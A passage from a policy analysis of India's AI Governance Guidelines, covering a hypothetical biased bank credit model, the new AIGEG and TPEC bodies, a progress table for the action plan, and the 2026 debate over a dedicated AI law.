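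The Committee also considered how regulators should treat honest mistakes. It noted that the Reserve Bank's committee on AI in finance had called for a "tolerant" stance towards "first time/one-off aberrations". The Committee was more guarded, saying that the rule of law is paramount, that each regulator decides how to enforce its rules, and that enforcement should prevent harm while leaving room for responsible innovation. Companies therefore cannot assume that a first offence will go unpunished. Tolerance for one-off mistakes is also hard to apply to software, because one fault can produce thousands of wrong decisions before anyone notices.

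Transparency reports are meant to show whether a company took care. They should assess the risk of harm to individuals and society in India, and could include impact assessments or the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies may give sensitive material to regulators in confidence, which protects trade secrets but also lets companies initially decide what the public sees.

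The Committee recommended a master circular, a single document listing the relevant regulations and best practices, to help companies find the rules that already apply. The action plan makes this a short-term task but does not name a publisher. The accountability chapter suggests the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as one possible source of such guidance. The AISI's role is advisory, so any circular it published could explain the law but would not bind the Reserve Bank or a court.

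### An invented case: a bank and its credit model

Suppose a bank in Pune buys a credit-scoring model from a start-up in Bengaluru. The start-up retrains the model on records that include few women with loans in their own names. Over the next six weeks, 3,000 women who run small shops apply to the bank, and it approves 45% of them instead of the usual 60%. The bank therefore approves 450 fewer loans, although the applicants are no riskier than before.

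The bank has some firm duties, but few of them address this problem directly:

| Duty or request | Source | Position of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, consent and accountability in automated lending | Reserve Bank's digital lending rules | Binding |
| Board-approved cyber policy, monitoring and incident reporting | Reserve Bank's 2016 cybersecurity framework | Binding |
| Reporting cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keeping logs for 180 days | CERT-In's 2022 directions | Binding, but a biased score alone is not clearly a cybersecurity incident |
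| Consent and purpose limits for personal data | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Law already passed; main duties apply from May 2027 |
| Board-approved AI policy and reports of AI failures | Reserve Bank committee's 2025 report | Recommended by that committee |
| Bias audit, transparency report and report to the national incidents database | The guidelines | Voluntary |

The cause of the fault determines whether the six-hour deadline applies. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, the bank would have to report the attack to CERT-In. But the drop in approvals might look the same with or without an attack, and the bank may need days to find the cause. A cautious bank would keep its logs and report early if it had grounds to suspect an attack.

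The model incident form in the Reserve Bank of India (2025) committee's report is the most practical guide for dealing with the bias itself. The bank would tick "credit decisioning", name the start-up as an outside vendor, and describe what the model should have done, what it did instead and how staff found out. It would then rate the impact and record its response, such as switching the model off. The form suggests that the committee expected lenders to report faults in software they bought from vendors, as well as in their own.

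It is much less clear who should compensate the women. The start-up may be responsible as the developer because it controlled the retraining, but the bank may be responsible as the deployer because it chose to use the new version and made the lending decisions. If the start-up checked the model's overall accuracy but not its results for women, and the bank installed the update without testing it, all three factors in graded liability matter. The guidelines give no way to divide the loss. They also do not settle whether a shopkeeper could claim against the start-up directly, or whether a contract capping the start-up's liability would leave the bank to pay the rest.

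TRAI's draft for telecoms is simpler because it makes operators responsible for the systems they buy. A similar rule in banking would let the women claim from the bank, which could then try to recover the money from the start-up. Parliament was still asking about this in 2026. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, listed responsibility and redress among the "foundational legal questions" facing the government.

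The complaint channel would help only women who suspected something was wrong. Each woman sees only her own refusal, so only the bank can see that approvals have fallen by a quarter. The guidelines call for clear explanations of AI systems as far as is technically feasible, but they do not specify what a refusal letter must contain. They also do not require the bank to reopen the applications once it has found the fault.

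## Who carries out the action plan, and what has been done

The Committee left enforcement to sectoral regulators and proposed new central bodies only to coordinate and advise. The government created two of these bodies in April 2026, but with a different chair and different members than the Committee had suggested. By the end of the year, the government had also turned to an AI law, which the action plan placed in its last phase.

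### The proposed division of work

Under the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, MeitY remains the ministry responsible for AI as a whole. The AI Governance Group (AIGG) would coordinate policy across ministries, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC). The AI Safety Institute (AISI) would do research, test systems and draft standards. Sectoral regulators would write the rules for their own industries, monitor harm and punish breaches.

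Suppose a health insurer's software rejects valid claims from elderly customers. The insurance regulator could investigate and penalise the insurer. The AISI could test the software and draft a method for finding the same fault elsewhere. TPEC could advise on whether banks face a similar risk, and the AIGG could decide whether several regulators need common guidance. If the law had a gap, MeitY could propose an amendment.

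The division of work is less clear for finding such gaps, because the Committee gave that job to the AIGG, TPEC and the AISI. The action plan lists a review of legal gaps as a short-term task but doesn't specify which of them should lead it, so each could reasonably wait for the others.

### From the AIGG to the AIGEG

On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in place of the proposed AIGG. IAPP called AIGEG India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. MeitY's order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), gives the group ten members.

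| | Proposed AIGG | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators | TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank and others | None |
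| Advisers | NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank), Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, NITI Aayog, National Security Council Secretariat |
| Mandate | Policy coordination, company accountability, national initiatives, innovation, risks and legal gaps | The same, plus jobs and the pace of AI deployment |

The new chair, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is a cabinet minister, so he can settle disputes between departments more easily than a scientific adviser could. But he also leads the ministry that promotes AI and subsidises Indian developers, and he holds the railways and broadcasting portfolios, as Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* noted.

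Leaving out the regulators is harder to defend. The order gives the AIGEG the job of coordinating policy across sectoral regulators, but none of them is a member. If the Reserve Bank and TRAI defined a serious AI incident differently, the group would have to reconcile the definitions without either regulator as a member. The Committee had asked for a "small" group but listed 14 institutions as possible members, so the government had to drop some, though it could have kept two or three regulators. The order is an office memorandum, an internal government instruction, and gives the group no legal power over regulators that Parliament created. It sets no budget or meeting schedule and doesn't require the group to publish its decisions.

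The economic mandate is new. Five of the nine terms of reference repeat the AIGG's proposed functions almost word for word, and a sixth, on national strategy, also comes from the guidelines. The other three follow from the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy. Its AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, argued that India should base its strategy on its own economic conditions instead of copying richer countries. According to the official statement Rediff published, the Survey also identified a need for an authority that could align the use of AI with "labour realities".

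The AIGEG is therefore to draw up a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, assess the effects on jobs in advance and plan for workers' transitions. According to the clean copy of the order in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, it is also to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The criteria include data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's capacity to adjust. For example, an automated call centre that works well might still fall under "defer" if thousands of people in one city would lose their jobs at once. The guidelines contain no "defer" category, and it is hard to reconcile with their principle of "Innovation over Restraint". The order doesn't specify whether a company would have to respect a "defer" label.

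### The expert committee and the safety institute

MeitY (2026) appointed TPEC in a separate order of the same date. The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, chairs it. The other members are Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the Committee; Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar; and representatives of the industry bodies Nasscom (software), the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT (hardware manufacturers).

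Industry holds three of the six seats. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* described this as a balance of academic expertise and industry perspective. That is fair, but the Committee had also wanted experts in law, public administration and national security, including law enforcement. The order reserves no seat for a lawyer, a police officer or a consumer group.

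*Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (News On AIR, 2026) reports a ministry statement that separates the AIGEG's strategic decisions from TPEC's expert advice. In practice the two bodies overlap, because Krishnan chairs TPEC and is also the convener of the AIGEG, which his minister chairs. A TPEC expert who thought that MeitY had made a mistake would therefore have to raise it through MeitY.

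There appears to be no public record of either body meeting or making a formal decision up to early December 2026. The best sign of activity is AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, an undated summary of a Business Standard report, which describes both bodies as discussing a risk framework that companies would have to follow when they launch AI services. This evidence is weak and, even if accurate, shows only that talks took place.

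The AISI already existed when the Committee wrote, and the Committee gave it ten functions, including testing methods, forecasting, training, and representing India in the international network of such institutes. The Committee recommended "adequate resources", a dedicated secretariat and a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office works with outside institutions. It didn't specify a budget or staff size. It also didn't propose a right to inspect models, so a developer could apparently refuse to have its model tested.

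The institute's output is difficult to judge. The government has approved 13 responsible AI projects in the institute's field, including the deepfake detectors, but the guidelines describe such work as part of the wider IndiaAI Mission. The AISI also belongs to the Mission, which may limit its independence because the Mission supports start-ups whose models the institute might test. The government moved the Mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, a member of the Committee, to the National Testing Agency under an order of 31 March 2026.

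### A plan without dates

The action plan has 11 short-term, five medium-term and four long-term items. It gives no dates for the three phases and no budget or responsible body for any item. A separate chart matches agencies to general functions, such as "issuing sector-specific rules", but not to the items themselves. Nobody can therefore show whether the master circular is late or which body would be responsible for the delay.

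The order of some items is also odd. The plan lists "Develop clear liability regimes" as a short-term task and amending laws as a medium-term one, even though the Committee thought the Information Technology Act needed amending to settle how liability applies to AI.

The guidelines give only one definite period, nine to twelve months, in a sentence about the compliance schedule that MeitY "may" publish. This could be the time for publishing the schedule or for complying with the measures. Counted from the launch, the period ended in November 2026. It is unclear whether MeitY has issued a schedule, though the word "may" means it did not promise one.

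### Progress on the 20 items

In the table below, "Done" means the result exists. "Begun" means there is public evidence of an official step towards it, such as a draft, a partial measure or a consultation in preparation. "Unconfirmed" means the available evidence doesn't establish that officials have taken the step, though they may have.

Some of the work marked as begun is older than the guidelines. Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, dates from July 2022. It now supports more than 36 languages and uses over 350 AI models, according to PIB, the government's press office. Bhashini counts as combining AI with DPI, but the guidelines did not cause it. India had also agreed to host the AI Impact Summit before the Committee finished the guidelines. The summit has taken place, and The Statesman's *India AI Mission modeled to address real-world challenges* reported on Krishnan's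 appearance there. The industry department's copyright review also began before the guidelines, and the department took comments on its working paper until 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*.

| Phase | Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Establish the AIGG | Done, in altered form | AIGEG order of 13 April 2026 |
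| Short | Constitute TPEC | Done | Order of 13 April 2026 |
| Short | Develop risk assessment and classification frameworks | Begun | TRAI's draft has three risk classes for telecoms |
| Short | Analyse regulatory gaps and suggest amendments | Begun | Copyright working paper of December 2025 |
| Short | Adopt voluntary frameworks | Begun | DEPA handbook of October 2026; extent of adoption unclear |
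| Short | Publish a master circular | Unconfirmed | None established |
| Short | Prepare for an incidents database and complaint channels | Begun | Incident-reporting standard for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, April 2026 |
| Short | Develop clear liability regimes | Begun | TRAI's draft makes operators responsible for systems they buy |
| Short | Expand access to data, compute and models | Begun | AIKosh grew from 1,500 to over 9,500 datasets by February 2026 |
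| Short | Launch awareness and training programmes | Begun | Free introductory course; training of regulators unclear |
| Short | Put safety tools into operation | Begun | 13 approved projects; extent of use unclear |
| Medium | Publish common standards | Begun | The same incident-reporting standard |
| Medium | Operate a national incidents database | Unconfirmed | No public sign of operation by early December 2026 |
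| Medium | Amend laws where needed | Begun | IT Rules amended in February 2026; the underlying Act still needs revision |
| Medium | Pilot regulatory sandboxes in high-risk fields | Unconfirmed | None established |
| Medium | Support the integration of DPI with AI | Begun | Bhashini; DEPA handbook |
| Long | Review and monitor the framework | Unconfirmed | AIGEG has the mandate; no review established |
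| Long | Adopt new laws | Begun | Consultation paper announced, then delayed |
| Long | Expand diplomacy and work on global standards | Begun | AI Impact Summit, February 2026 |
| Long | Conduct horizon-scanning and scenario planning | Unconfirmed | TPEC is to report on emerging capabilities; no exercise established |

Two items in the action plan are done, 13 have begun and five are unconfirmed. The two finished items were the easiest, since a ministry can create a committee with a memorandum. Much of the other progress is narrower than the count suggests. The evidence for four of the 13 items that have begun comes from telecoms, and in two of those cases it is a draft that TRAI has not yet finalised. Much less has changed for insurers or hospitals.

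The master circular is the most puzzling gap, because it needs no new law and little money, and it would most help small firms that can't afford lawyers.

### How an AI law moved up the agenda

The Committee listed new laws as a long-term measure to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities". When the guidelines came out, Krishnan said the government had no immediate plans for a new AI law. By July 2026 he was more open to one. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported his view that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges of AI, but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed. The concerns included cyber threats and deepfakes.

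On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He asked his department for a "regulation-focused" paper and called safety "the most important point", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) listed the other themes as a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) said the paper was to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, so the minister was still using the Committee's vocabulary at that stage.

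Two weeks later, at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A report in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) likewise described the planned consultation as one on legislation.

The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to worldwide concern over AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement on cryptography that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A pause to take account of such news is understandable, but the Committee had argued that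 legislation struggles to keep up with AI, and in this case a consultation paper was overtaken by developments in AI before the ministry could publish it.

A consultation paper comes before a bill and does not commit India to a comprehensive AI act. The government could still choose a short statute on a few dangers or amend the Information Technology Act. The plan gives no starting date for its "long term", so it is impossible to tell whether the law is ahead of schedule. But the government has taken up one of the plan's last items while some of the first remain unfinished.

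### Voluntary or binding rules

The Committee preferred voluntary rules because they are easier to revise than an Act and, as Ravindran argued, less likely to slow adoption. Adoption matters in India because many farms, clinics and small firms have yet to benefit from AI. The Committee also expected voluntary measures to produce evidence that regulators could later base binding rules on.

The argument from evidence is the weakest of these. A company whose recruitment software marks down women has more reason to keep quiet than one whose software works well. Voluntary reports would therefore tend to understate the harm, and regulators who waited for them might wait too long. The Tech Policy Press critique of self-regulation also has some merit, because the Committee set no threshold at which regulators should make the baseline measures compulsory.

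Vaishnaw is now the most prominent person to hold the opposite view, which Krishnan shares more tentatively. They argue that the risks have grown since 2025. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, where a single capable model could help an attacker strike many targets, but less so for deepfakes, because the February 2026 rules already bind the platforms and toolmakers and a new Act would have to add something to them. Vaishnaw conceded in October that legislation alone can't govern AI, and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks.

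The two camps are closer than they appear. The Committee never opposed binding rules from the Reserve Bank or TRAI, and the minister doesn't expect a statute to replace technical safeguards. They differ over whether Parliament should add general duties to the sectoral ones. A general law might do little for a bank, and having a second authority check the same credit model might cause confusion. But no sectoral regulator is obviously responsible for the AI a furniture maker uses to screen job applicants, so a general law could fill a gap there. It could also make incident reports compulsory across the economy and give the AISI a right to test the most capable models, including those of foreign developers that sell in India.

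If an AI act took as long as the data protection law to come into full effect, companies would remain under the voluntary measures and sectoral rules into the 2030s. The data protection law needs almost four years from its passage, although Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law & Policy 2026* reported that MeitY had talked in closed meetings about speeding this up.
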